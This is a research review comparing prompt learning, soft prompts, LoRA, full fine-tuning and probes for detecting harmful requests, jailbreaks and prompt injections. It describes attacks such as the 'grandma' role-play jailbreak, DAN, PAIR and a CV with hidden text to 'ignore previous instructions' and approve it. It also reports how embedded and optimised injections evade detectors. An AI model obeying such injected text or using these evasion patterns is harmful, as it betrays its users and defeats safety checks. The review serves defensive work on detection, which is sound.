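# Prompt learning and fine-tuning for detecting malicious inputs to language models

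## What counts as a malicious input, and how is a detector scored?

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation of it. Chatbots, email assistants and coding agents run on such models. The text comes from the company that built the application, the person using it, and whoever wrote the emails, web pages or files that the model opens while it works. Some of this text is malicious. Its writer may be asking for help with something harmful, trying to get around the training that makes the model refuse, or hiding instructions in material that the model should only read.

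A detector is any model, or part of a model, that labels inputs as malicious or benign, usually so that the application can block the malicious ones. Developers can turn a language model into a detector by changing the text or vectors placed before the input, which leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. They can also fine-tune the model, which changes its weights through further training on labelled examples. Researchers haven't settled which approach makes the better detector, partly because they test on different kinds of input and score the results differently.

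### Three kinds of malicious input

The simplest kind of malicious input is a harmful request made without any trick, such as a user politely asking for an email that will pass as a security notice from a bank. Such a request can be recognized only by its content.

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model comply with a request it learned to refuse. In the well-known "grandma" exploit, the user asks the model to play a late grandmother who used to tell bedtime stories, and to tell the forbidden material as one of those stories, so the request looks like simple role-play.

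Prompt injection places an instruction in outside data so that the model obeys it instead of its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate has added hidden text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This can work because a language model has no built-in division between instructions and data, and predicts the next piece of text from everything in its input.

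The attacker also differs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies a jailbreak as coming from the person using the model, and an indirect prompt injection as coming from a third party and often harming the user. But the terms are not used uniformly. NIST also describes direct prompt injection, where users themselves add instructions on top of the application's own. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak by its goal and target, an attack on the model's safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, the overriding of trusted instructions. Under these definitions the two overlap, but neither contains the other. Getting a company's support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it breaks the application's rules without attacking the safety training. The grandma exploit is only a jailbreak when sent to a model with no application around it,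 because there are no instructions to override.

A detector trained to spot harmful subject matter may miss the sentence hidden in the CV, which would be innocent if the recruiter had typed it and is an attack only because of its position. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) accordingly treats injection as a matter of "instruction-boundary confusion" and not merely of harmful text.

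*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how far detection rates diverge, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 inputs in total. Two of the detectors were guard models from Meta, which are separate language models fine-tuned to detect malicious inputs. Another was a prompted judge, a general model (here Llama-3.1-8B) that labels inputs by following written instructions, with its weights unchanged.

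| Share of inputs flagged (%), from Fomin | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Prompted Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4 | 36.7 | 85.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9 | 48.5 | 60.0 |
| Indirect prompt injections | 27.4 | 37.3 | 7.1 |
| Benign inputs | 3.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

Llama Guard, which is trained mainly on harmful requests, catches nearly all of them but misses about seven in ten jailbreaks. The prompted judge does better on jailbreaks but misses almost every injection. A detector's average score over all three kinds of input would depend mostly on how many of each the researcher included.

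In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) looked for the cause by testing two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 and a classifier from the company ProtectAI in a small controlled experiment. Biswas presented instructions with harmful and with harmless wording, each alone and then inside an ordinary document. A detector sensitive to injection as such should score the embedded version higher, but none did so to any useful degree. A harmlessly worded instruction inside a document is a genuine injection, yet these received average attack probabilities of only 0.070 from ProtectAI's classifier and 0.005 and 0.003 from the two Prompt Guards. ProtectAI's classifier had given the same instructions 0.523 when they stood alone, so the surrounding document lowered the score. Length does not explain the drop, since the instruction scored 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless padding around it and 0.007 with 600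 characters of coherent text.

### Labelling an input and behaving safely

Guard models and prompted judges label inputs. The answering model, which serves the user, should refuse a malicious request or ignore an injected instruction that reaches it. Research on "defences" covers both tasks, and readers can easily mistake a result on one for a result on the other.

Against a system with an input filter, a jailbreak succeeds only if the filter lets the input through and the answering model then produces harmful content. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get what the attacker wanted from the whole system, and the "pass guardrail rate" is the share that the filter lets through. A low attack success rate may be due to a good filter or to an answering model that would have refused anyway.

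Recognition and refusal can also occur separately within one model. *HARC* (2026) tracks two directions in a model's internal activations, one associated with harmfulness and the other with refusal, while the model reads different jailbreaks. A role-play attack known as DAN weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, had roughly the opposite effect, with the harmfulness signal turning negative while the refusal signal was active. A model that complies with a DAN prompt has therefore behaved unsafely, but it may still have recognized the harm internally.

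The two larger detectors' labels had almost no relation to whether an attack would work. When Biswas ran the injections against two small Qwen models with no other defence, the injections succeeded 41% and 43% of the time. Those the detectors had missed succeeded 38% to 44% of the time, and those they had caught succeeded 37% to 46% of the time.

Studies of how often a model refuses requests provide only indirect evidence about how well it detects harmful ones. Suppose a developer adds a safety prompt, written instructions placed before the user's message that tell the answering model to refuse harmful requests, and the model then gives fewer harmful answers. It may now recognise harm better, or it may refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), who score models by their refusals in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, state that these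 scores do not directly measure the ability to recognise harmful requests.

### Rates, thresholds and unfamiliar data

Two rates describe a detector at any one setting. The true-positive rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Neither rate means much alone. For example, Fomin tested a classifier from the firm deepset that caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of benign inputs.

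Most detectors produce a score and flag inputs that score above a threshold. A prompted judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, although a researcher who can see the model's probabilities may recover a score by comparing the probability of "Yes" with that of "No", as Biswas did. Lowering the threshold can raise the true positive rate and the false positive rate but never lower them. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other across all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

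AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an application has to choose one. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign inputs in one set of standalone prompts, then applied the same threshold to other data. On injections inside emails and tables that redirect a model's output, a prompted judge built on Qwen2.5-7B had a respectable AUC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of the attacks. Most of the attacks scored higher than most benign documents, but still fell below the threshold chosen on the standalone prompts.

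Out-of-distribution data come from a source, or belong to a kind of input, that is absent from the training data. (For a prompted judge with no training examples, the data used to set its prompt and threshold take the place of training data.) An in-distribution test uses fresh examples from the same sources as the training set. Fomin ran both kinds of test on a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a model whose weights stay fixed. The usual procedure, which mixes all the datasets and tests on a random held-out portion, gave an AUC of 0.996. AUC fell to 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each in turn. Even this procedure covers only new sources of existing attacks, and an attacker who studies the detector and adapts to it may evade it more often still.

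### Discriminability and criterion

When a new prompt or a round of training makes a detector catch more attacks, it may have become better at telling malicious inputs from benign ones, or it may just flag more readily. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that every input yields some amount of evidence, that malicious inputs yield more of it on average, and that the two groups overlap. Discriminability, written d', is the distance between the two groups; *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) expresses it in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The formulas need only the two rates:

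d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The hit rate, H, is the true-positive rate, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the false-positive rate. The function z(p) gives the point on the standard normal curve that has a share p of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half the area lies below the mean, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1.

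A detector that flags 84% of malicious inputs and 16% of benign ones has a d' of 1 − (−1), or about 2, and a c of about 0. A second detector flags 50% of malicious inputs and 2.3% of benign ones. Its z(H) is 0 and its z(FA) is about −2, so its d' is also about 2, but its c is about 1. The second detector is stricter because it has a higher threshold for flagging inputs, but it is no better at distinguishing malicious inputs from benign ones. On the same assumptions, both have an AUC of about 0.92.

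The choice between them still matters in practice. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are malicious, the first detector blocks 84 attacks and about 1,580 innocent messages, while the second blocks 50 attacks and about 230 innocent messages. A developer could turn one into the other by moving the threshold, without a new prompt or any training. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a paper on a model that assesses damaged buildings, concludes more generally that classification metrics alone cannot distinguish a model that has learned something from one that has become more likely to raise an alarm.

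Published results on Prompt Guard 2 show how much the choice of threshold can matter. The model caught 48.5% of jailbreaks in Fomin's tests, while its larger version caught 99% in Biswas's. But Biswas used a very low threshold, 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model also flagged 16.6% of the benign prompts in the jailbreak set, compared with 0.4% of Fomin's benign inputs. Fomin's rates give a d' of about 2.6 and a c of about 1.3, and Biswas's give a d' of about 3.3 and a c of about −0.7. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the difference in criterion, while differences between the datasets may account for the gap in d'.

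The same arithmetic helps explain why the prompted judge missed 80.5% of injections. Biswas calls this a pure calibration failure, meaning that only the threshold was wrong. The rise in c from about 0.9 on the standalone prompts to about 2 on the injections supports that reading. But d' also fell from about 2.8 to about 2.2, and AUC from 0.960 to 0.909, so the judge lost some ability to tell attacks from benign inputs. The figures for the injections are rough because they rest on a single flagged document among nearly 780 benign ones.

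The formulas for d' assume that scores follow a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, but real scores may not. A rate of exactly 0 or 100% makes z infinite, so researchers apply a small correction to the counts in those cases. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that d' also depends on which requests are in the test and how hard they are, so values from different datasets are not directly comparable.

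A method of building a detector should be judged by whether it raises d' or only moves c, and whether the gain holds on data from new sources. A detector can show a gain on familiar data that it loses on new data. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) found in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* that small fine-tuned classifiers did better than a larger prompted model on familiar data but worse on two of three unfamiliar collections. In some cases, no change of threshold would have closed the gap.

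## How do prompts, learned prompts and fine-tuning each make a detector?

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors, called embeddings, pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vectors it receives by matrices of weights and sends the results, called activations, to the next layer. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

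A developer can build a detector by intervening at any of several points along this path. A written prompt changes only the text. A soft prompt puts trained vectors where the embeddings of a written prompt would go. Fine-tuning changes the matrices, either by adding a small update to them (LoRA) or by training them in full. A probe reads the activations without changing anything.

### Written instructions and examples

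A developer makes a prompted judge by putting a safety policy before the input and telling a general model to answer with a word such as BLOCK or ALLOW. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, write the judge as a function f(p, x), where f is the model, p the prompt and x the input. It returns 1 for block and 0 for pass. Changing the prompt therefore makes a different detector from the same weights.

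*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) breaks prompting into three steps. First, a template wraps the input and leaves a slot for the answer, as in "[input] This request is ___". The model then finds the most probable word for the slot, and finally a fixed mapping turns that word into a label. Because several words can mean the same thing, *OpenPrompt* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2021) lets a developer assign more than one word to each label and combine their scores.

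Prompting depends on what the model can already do. Alderete and colleagues had two 400-million-parameter models, neither trained for the task, classify inputs as "safe" or "unsafe", and both scored at chance.

A developer can change a prompted judge's policy by editing a sentence, but Jawad and colleagues warn that small edits can change verdicts unintentionally. The prompt may also be the only control available. They note that Anthropic's interface for Claude has no option to return token probabilities, and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. A judge built on one of these models has no probability threshold to adjust, so the developer has to reword the prompt to make it stricter.

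The developer can also add labelled examples to the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The simplest version uses the same examples in every prompt. *CorrectGuard* (2026) did this for a related task, predicting whether a guardrail had labelled an input correctly. A program picked the examples once from the available data.

The alternative is to choose examples that resemble the input. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how a developer who has seen only a few cases of a new jailbreak can block its variants. They had a language model write 1,000 imitations for each type of attack. For each input, their system found the five stored attacks with the most similar embeddings and gave them as examples to Llama Guard 2, a guard model that Meta had already fine-tuned. The method therefore combines examples with trained weights. Retrieval gets around a limit that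 Liu and colleagues described in 2021, which is that a prompt cannot make use of a large training set because many examples make it slow to process.

### Searching for better wording

A program can also do the rewriting. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) starts with a plain instruction and a set of labelled examples. The program runs the instruction on 64 examples and collects the errors. It shows a language model four errors at a time and asks what in the instruction could have caused them. The model then rewrites the instruction to fix each fault it named, and paraphrases the rewrites to add variety. The program tests the candidates on small samples of data, keeps the best four, and repeats the process with those, for six rounds in all.

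The "gradient" in the title is a written criticism, named by analogy with the gradient in ordinary training, which is a calculated direction in which to move each number. Because the criticism is text, the search works on any model that accepts and returns text.

Jailbreak detection was one of the four test tasks, with 452 inputs in several languages and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The full search reached an F1 score of 0.85, while generating many candidates in a single round reached 0.80. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. The test set held only 150 inputs, so the two scores differ by just a few cases.

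Developers can now optimise prompts with ready-made tools. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) used a programming library called DSPy to optimise a jailbreak-detecting prompt for GPT-4o-mini. Some optimisers search for the instruction and the examples together. *CorrectGuard* used one of these in a second version of its experiment and repeated the search for each held-out dataset, so there was no single best instruction across the tests.

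A search that maximises F1 may choose a prompt that is stricter or laxer than the developer needs, because F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms in one score. Jawad and colleagues instead fix a maximum missed-attack rate, α, and look for the prompt that lets through the most benign inputs within that limit. Their simpler procedure generates a pool of prompts with an existing optimiser, counts how many attacks each prompt misses in held-out data, and uses that count to calculate an upper bound on the prompt's true missed-attack rate. The bound becomes more conservative as the pool grows, because a poor prompt is more likely to look good by luck when there are more candidates.

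With ten candidate prompts, an α of 5% and a 5% tolerance for error, even a prompt that misses nothing must be tested on at least 104 attacks to qualify. If no prompt qualifies, the procedure returns nothing. A second procedure avoids this by using the test results to search for better prompts. It rewrites failing prompts to catch the attacks they missed, and passing prompts to admit the benign inputs they wrongly blocked. Both guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test data, so they don't cover new kinds of attack.

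### Soft prompts

Searching over words is awkward because words can't be adjusted in small steps. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) instead put a few trainable vectors, which need not correspond to words, in front of the input's embeddings and adjusted them by gradient descent.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, use five such vectors, together written t. Each is as long as a token's embedding. Training goes as follows:

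1. Fill t with random numbers.
2. Place t before the embeddings of a training input x, and run the frozen model on the combined sequence [t; x].
3. Compute the loss, −log p(y | [t; x]), which is small when the model gives the correct output y a high probability.
4. Calculate how the loss would change with each number in t, and move t a little in the direction that lowers it. The weights stay as they are.
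5. Repeat with the next batch of inputs.

Chen and colleagues train a model to ignore injected instructions, so their y is a normal answer to the user's actual request. To train a detector instead, the developer uses the label as y. *You Only Prompt Once* (He, Zannettou and colleagues, 2023) does this for toxic comments, with "Yes" and "No" as the labels. It uses prefix tuning, a variant that adds trainable vectors at every layer, not just at the input.

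Freezing the weights saves storage but little computation. The developer only has to store a file of about 20,000 numbers, which can be attached to the model or left off. But the vectors t enter at the model's input and the loss is computed from its output, so the training program still has to carry the gradient back through every layer. Chen and colleagues found that training their vectors takes about as much computation as a defence that changes the weights. Training also requires access to the model's internals, so customers who can only send text to a hosted model can't use this method.

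Nobody can read a soft prompt to check what policy it contains. Lester and colleagues tried starting the prompt's vectors from the embeddings of the label words. After training, the vocabulary words nearest to the vectors were usually still those labels, but the researchers could not interpret the prompt beyond that. A prompt found by searching over wording is ordinary text, so a developer can read it and correct it by hand.

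### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning uses the same training loop but updates the model's weights. Alderete and colleagues trained their 400-million-weight models on 29,095 labelled prompts in batches of 16. Each of the 1,818 steps could adjust every weight, including the embeddings.

LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains an addition to it:

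W + sBA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, called the rank, is small. A condenses the layer's input into r numbers, B expands those into a correction to the layer's output, and s scales the correction. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves as before. Hu and colleagues set s to α/r, where α is a constant the developer chooses (unrelated to the missed-attack limit above). Alderete and colleagues use α/√r, which stops the gradients from shrinking as the rank rises. With α at 64 and r at 16, their s is 16, where the original formula would give 4.

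A matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 has 1,048,576 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 16,384 each, so LoRA trains 32,768 weights, or about 3% as many. The correction can then vary in only 16 independent directions, while a full update could use all 1,024. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a new task needs few directions, and found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3. But Alderete and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues in which capturing most of a full fine-tuning update took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA. A detector may not need the extra directions, since it has only two labels to tell apart.

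Once training ends, the developer can add sBA to W permanently, and the model then runs at its original speed.

| Method | Numbers trained | Size of the model (weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction, examples or searched wording | 0 | any |
| Soft prompt of five vectors (Chen and colleagues) | about 20,000 | 7–8 billion |
| LoRA at rank 16 (Alderete and colleagues) | 8,114,176 | 400 million |
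| Full fine-tuning (Alderete and colleagues) | 396 million | 400 million |

The soft prompt in the table belongs to a much larger model, so the table understates how much smaller a soft prompt is than the other methods' trained weights. In the 400-million-weight model, each vector has 1,024 numbers, so a soft prompt of five vectors would have 5,120. LoRA trains nearly 1,600 times as many, and full fine-tuning trains about 49 times as many as LoRA.

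A developer can also fine-tune a model that is already a detector. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the known jailbreaks, the imitations and a set of benign prompts. They then reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been. Without that step, the guard could have stopped more attacks just because its threshold was stricter.

### Probes

To build a probe, the developer runs the model on an input as usual and copies the activations from one layer as a vector h. A small classifier then computes a score:

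score = σ(w·h + b)

Here w holds one trained weight for each number in h, b is a trained constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. For activations of 1,024 numbers, the probe has 1,025 trainable parameters. The probe sits outside the model, so training it sends no gradients through the model's layers. The developer can run the model once over the training data, save the activations, and fit the probe to them.

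A probe of this kind can only draw a flat boundary through the model's existing activations. If malicious and benign inputs are mixed together at the layer it reads, the probe cannot separate them, whereas fine-tuning can change the layers below until they separate. But a probe can detect information that the model doesn't act on, such as the harmfulness signal that *HARC* found intact under the DAN attack.

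Peng and colleagues tested a method similar to the probe. A separate embedding model turned each prompt into a vector, and a classifier of the same simple form as the probe labelled it. This method doesn't need access to the answering model's activations, but it also gives no information about how that model processed the attack.

### How the model gives its verdict

A developer who fine-tunes a detector must also choose the form of its answer, because training computes the loss on that answer. Alderete and colleagues compared three forms and described what each requires of the weights.

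A classification head is a small new network on top of the model that outputs one score per label. One such head had about a million weights and was trained in full even when the rest of the model was trained only with LoRA. The layers below the head have to make safe and unsafe prompts separable, and the head learns the boundary between them. The developer can then set a threshold on the score.

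Generating the label as text requires no new parts in the model. The prompt to be classified is placed in a fixed template that ends with "VERDICT:", and the next word the model generates is the answer. The model's output layer spreads probability over some 50,000 tokens, so training has to shift it onto "safe" and "unsafe" and away from everything else, including synonyms. Alderete and colleagues kept the output layer frozen under LoRA, so training could change the verdict only by changing the activations that feed into that layer.

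The model can also learn to follow its label with a one-sentence reason. The loss then covers an average of 37 tokens, instead of two for the label alone (the word and an end marker). A larger model, Ministral 3 8B, wrote the reasons for the training data after seeing each prompt and its correct label. The finished detector gives its verdict before the reason, so the reason can help only during training. Training with reasons raised LoRA's accuracy by four percentage points, although Alderete and colleagues had predicted that the longer answer would be harder for LoRA to learn. Some guard models, such as GuardReasoner, reason before they answer. Their reasoning can change the verdict, but the application has to wait for it.

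The choice of model limits the form a detector can take. Encoders, which read a whole text at once but do not generate text, can use a classification head or fill in a blank with a label word. Only a model that generates text can also give a reason for its label.

### What authors mean by "prompt learning"

NVIDIA's *How to Create a Custom Language Model* uses "prompt learning" to mean only soft prompts, and classes them as a form of fine-tuning even though the model's weights stay frozen. He et al. also include handwritten prompts, and Ding et al. further include methods that train the prompt and the model's weights together.

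Liu and colleagues use "prompt-based learning" for an even wider family of methods, including one branch that keeps the prompt fixed and trains only the weights. Alderete and colleagues train their generated-label detectors this way, keeping the frame fixed, but call them fine-tuned. The same experiment could therefore appear on either side of a comparison between "prompt learning" and "fine-tuning".

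When comparing detectors, it is clearer to separate methods by whether they change the model's weights. Prompt learning then means optimising a prompt while the weights stay fixed, and it includes both searched wording and soft prompts. It excludes handwritten instructions that were never optimised. He and colleagues report that "prompt learning" matched or beat models trained specifically to handle toxic text, but they used trained vectors, so the results are weak evidence of how well a written instruction would do.

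## Can a learned prompt match fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues trained a soft prompt of about 20,000 parameters to resist prompt injection. It blocked ordinary injections about as well as their LoRA update to the same models, which changes more than 20 million parameters, or about 0.34% of the weights. In large models, soft prompts have also matched full fine-tuning on general language tests. But they do worse against stronger attacks, they are easy to train badly, and hardly anyone has compared them with fine-tuning at labelling jailbreaks and injections.

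### Model size and training settings

Lester and colleagues gave early evidence for soft prompts in 2021 using T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion weights. They trained a soft prompt of 100 vectors for each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of English comprehension, and compared the results with fine-tuning all the weights of the same models. Soft prompts did clearly worse in the small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion weights, even though fine-tuning trained over 20,000 times as many numbers. Written prompts were much further behind fine-tuning. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with examples in its prompt, while the largest T5 scored 89.3 after fine-tuning.

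Soft prompts were also easier to train for larger models. The largest model did well with a prompt of only one vector and with random starting values, either of which reduced the smaller models' performance.

Lester and colleagues also expected soft prompts to cope better with unfamiliar data. Training can't alter a frozen model's general knowledge of language, so there is less scope to memorise the quirks of one dataset. They trained both methods to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, where the soft prompt reached an F1 of 94.8 and full fine-tuning 94.9, and then tested them on six other datasets. On questions about school textbooks, the soft prompt scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning 54.3. On the other five datasets, the soft prompt led by 0.4 to 1.2 points on three and trailed by 1.2 and 1.8 points on two.

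A second test, on recognising paraphrases, also gave mixed results. Soft prompts trained on Quora questions beat full fine-tuning by 3.2 points of accuracy on sentences from the news. When trained on the news sentences and tested on the Quora questions, they scored half a point higher than full fine-tuning on accuracy but 1.2 points lower on F1. The evidence that frozen weights transfer better was therefore one large difference and a few small ones, and none of the data concerned safety.

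More recent results look much worse for soft prompts. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B on 27 general datasets with seven methods. Soft prompts averaged 50.0 and LoRA averaged 80.1. Llama-3-8B is nearly as large as the biggest T5, so the gap should have been small on Lester and colleagues' account.

However, the untrained model averages about 57, so the soft prompts made its average score worse. On a large dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the soft prompt raised the score only from 59.2 to 59.9, while LoRA raised it to 91.1. The most likely cause is the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the trained values. Belanec and colleagues used 0.00005 for every method. Lester and colleagues used 0.3 for soft prompts, which is 6,000 times higher, though with a different optimiser.

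Chen and colleagues' experiments show how much the learning rate can matter. With no defence, 69.2% of injections succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a single vector trained at a learning rate of 0.01 left the figure at 71.6%, while one trained at 0.1 cut it to 0.5% and one trained at 1 cut it to 11.1%. Belanec and colleagues suggest that soft prompts would need settings tuned for each dataset. Their benchmark is good evidence that soft prompts are harder to train than LoRA, but it doesn't show how well a properly trained soft prompt would do.

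Prefix tuning, the variant that trains vectors at every layer, has performed no better. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefix tuning scored lower than LoRA on three classification tests when both methods added a similar number of parameters, and that few developers now use prefix tuning.

### Labelling toxic text

The closest comparisons that score predicted labels are on toxic comments, a related problem. He et al. (2023) trained a separate soft prompt for each of five datasets of toxic and benign posts. With the smallest T5, the soft prompts reached an average F1 of 0.766, compared with 0.165 for a written prompt asking whether the text was rude or disrespectful.

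Much of that difference may come from the soft prompt's lower criterion for answering "Yes" rather than from better discriminability, and F1 cannot separate the two. He and colleagues balanced the collections so that half the posts were toxic, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.667. The written prompt scored 0.165 because the model almost never answered "Yes" and caught only about a tenth of the toxic posts. With the largest T5 they tried, the written prompt scored 0.630 and the soft prompts 0.772. These models were built before developers routinely trained models to follow instructions, so a written prompt would probably do better now.

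The main baselines in He and colleagues' study were three ready-made detectors: Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, and two small models that their developers had fine-tuned on other toxicity data. They averaged 0.690, 0.633 and 0.620, lower than four of the five models with soft prompts. But each soft prompt was trained on the same collection it was tested on, and the ready-made detectors were not, so the comparison is between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data. Even so, Perspective beat every soft prompt on one of the five collections.

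He and colleagues fine-tuned a whole model of their own in only two cases:

- On tweets about the 2020 US election, the smallest T5 reached an accuracy of 0.712 with a soft prompt after 6 minutes of training. Full fine-tuning reached 0.619 after 100 minutes. There were only 586 training tweets and 118 test tweets, so the gap amounts to about 11 tweets. When He and colleagues checked the 20 errors of a larger T5 on this collection, they judged that half of the tweets had the wrong label to begin with.
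- In marking which words made a comment toxic, the largest T5 scored an F1 of 0.643 with a soft prompt and 0.628 with full fine-tuning.

Both results favour the soft prompt, but the first is too small to carry much weight and the second is nearly a tie.

The soft prompts did not transfer well. He and colleagues trained prompts on one collection and tested them on each of the others, using the middle-sized T5. The F1 scores ranged from 0.297 to 0.733 and averaged 0.55, compared with 0.805 when the prompts were tested on the same collection they were trained on. Only three of the 20 pairings scored higher than flagging every input would. Part of the drop is because the collections define toxicity differently. One covers only hatred of politicians, while another includes insults, humiliation and threats. Prompts trained on that broader collection transferred best. These results show that a detector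 can overfit to its training source even when the model's weights are frozen. He and colleagues did not run the same test on a fine-tuned model, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning would have transferred better or worse.

In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) trained soft prompts of ten vectors on a much larger model, Google's PaLM, which has 62 billion weights. One of their tests resembles jailbreak detection because it uses offensive sentences that people wrote specifically to get past a classifier. With 2,000 training examples, the soft prompt reached an F1 of 0.91 on these sentences. BERT, a small encoder that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on 24,000 examples, scored 0.67, as did PaLM with up to 12 examples written into its prompt.

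The two PaLM detectors use the same weights, so comparing them suggests that training vectors on 2,000 examples can achieve more than showing the model a dozen. The comparison with BERT changes both the method and the size of the model, so it can't separate their effects. A fair test would also fine-tune PaLM on the same 2,000 examples. Mozes and colleagues mention that fine-tuning large models on small datasets can lead to overfitting, but they report no scores for it.

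Their results also show that a large model needs few examples. With 80 examples, the soft prompt on PaLM scored 0.77, while the 11-billion-weight T5 scored 0.18. T5 reached 0.91 with 2,000 examples, so a developer who stopped at 80 would have concluded that the method had failed.

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains a soft prompt as a guard and tests how accurately it labels jailbreaks or injections. The recent comparisons measure how safely the answering model behaves, which is only indirect evidence about detection.

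### Ignoring injected instructions

Chen and colleagues, in July 2025, came closest to changing only the training method. They trained a soft prompt, a LoRA update and a full fine-tune for each of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using the same loss and the same 51,000 examples, half of which contained an injection. Each method made one pass through the data at its own learning rate. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four models.

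| Attack success rate (%) | No defence | Five learned vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker (31,000 cases) | 27.0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| SEP (9,100 cases) | 79.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| CyberSecEval2 (55 cases) | 40.5 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 8.2 |
| InjecAgent (1,000 cases) | 26.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| AlpacaFarm (208 cases), ordinary attacks | 74.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| AlpacaFarm, optimised attacks | 95.2 | 48.8 | 38.4 | 28.8 |

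The learned vectors did about as well as LoRA against ordinary attacks. On TaskTracker, the largest benchmark, both let through the same share of attacks on average. Chen and colleagues also tested SecAlign, a LoRA defence with a different training objective, which let through 0.51% on that benchmark. Written prompts, such as a reminder to ignore instructions in the data, let through more than 11%.

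Full fine-tuning had the lowest average attack success rate in every row, and its advantage was largest against optimised attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and tailors the injection to it. The learned vectors only halved the success rate of these attacks. SecAlign's rate was 37.4%, close to that of the other LoRA defence.

These averages combine very different results across models, so a developer who tested only one model could find either method more robust. On Llama-3-8B, the optimised attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time against the learned vectors and 4.8% against LoRA. On Falcon3-7B, they succeeded 59.4% of the time against the vectors and 73.1% against LoRA.

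Fine-tuning reduced the usefulness of one model, Falcon3, more than the learned vectors did. Full fine-tuning lowered the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's from 30.7% to 25.3%, while the learned vectors lowered it to 29.2%.

InjecAgent is the benchmark least like the training data. The model works as an agent that calls software tools, and an attack succeeds if the model calls the attacker's tool. Soft prompts let through more than three times as many attacks as LoRA here, although they should have done well if freezing the model's weights improved transfer. Most of the gap comes from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where 15.8% of attacks got past the soft prompts and 2.1% got past LoRA. The two methods were close on the other three models. Chen and colleagues' data therefore don't support the hope that soft prompts generalise better, and are only weak evidence that they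 generalise worse.

The experiment also compares learned vectors with learned wording. Chen and colleagues ran an automatic optimiser, TextGrad, for 150 steps to search for a more effective written defence. On TaskTracker, the resulting prompts let through about 21% of attacks on average. On Llama-3-8B only 0.25% of attacks succeeded, but the optimised prompt made the model's answers much worse. The share of its SEP answers that judges preferred to a reference model's fell from half to 1.1%.

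Chen and colleagues think that vectors do better because they can take values that no word has. The absolute values of the numbers in a learned vector add up to about 4,300 on average in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 34 for an ordinary token. But most of this size comes from the random values that training starts from, which would already add up to nearly 3,300. When the researchers instead started 20 vectors from the words of a written instruction, training still reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks to zero, but the model's answers got worse.

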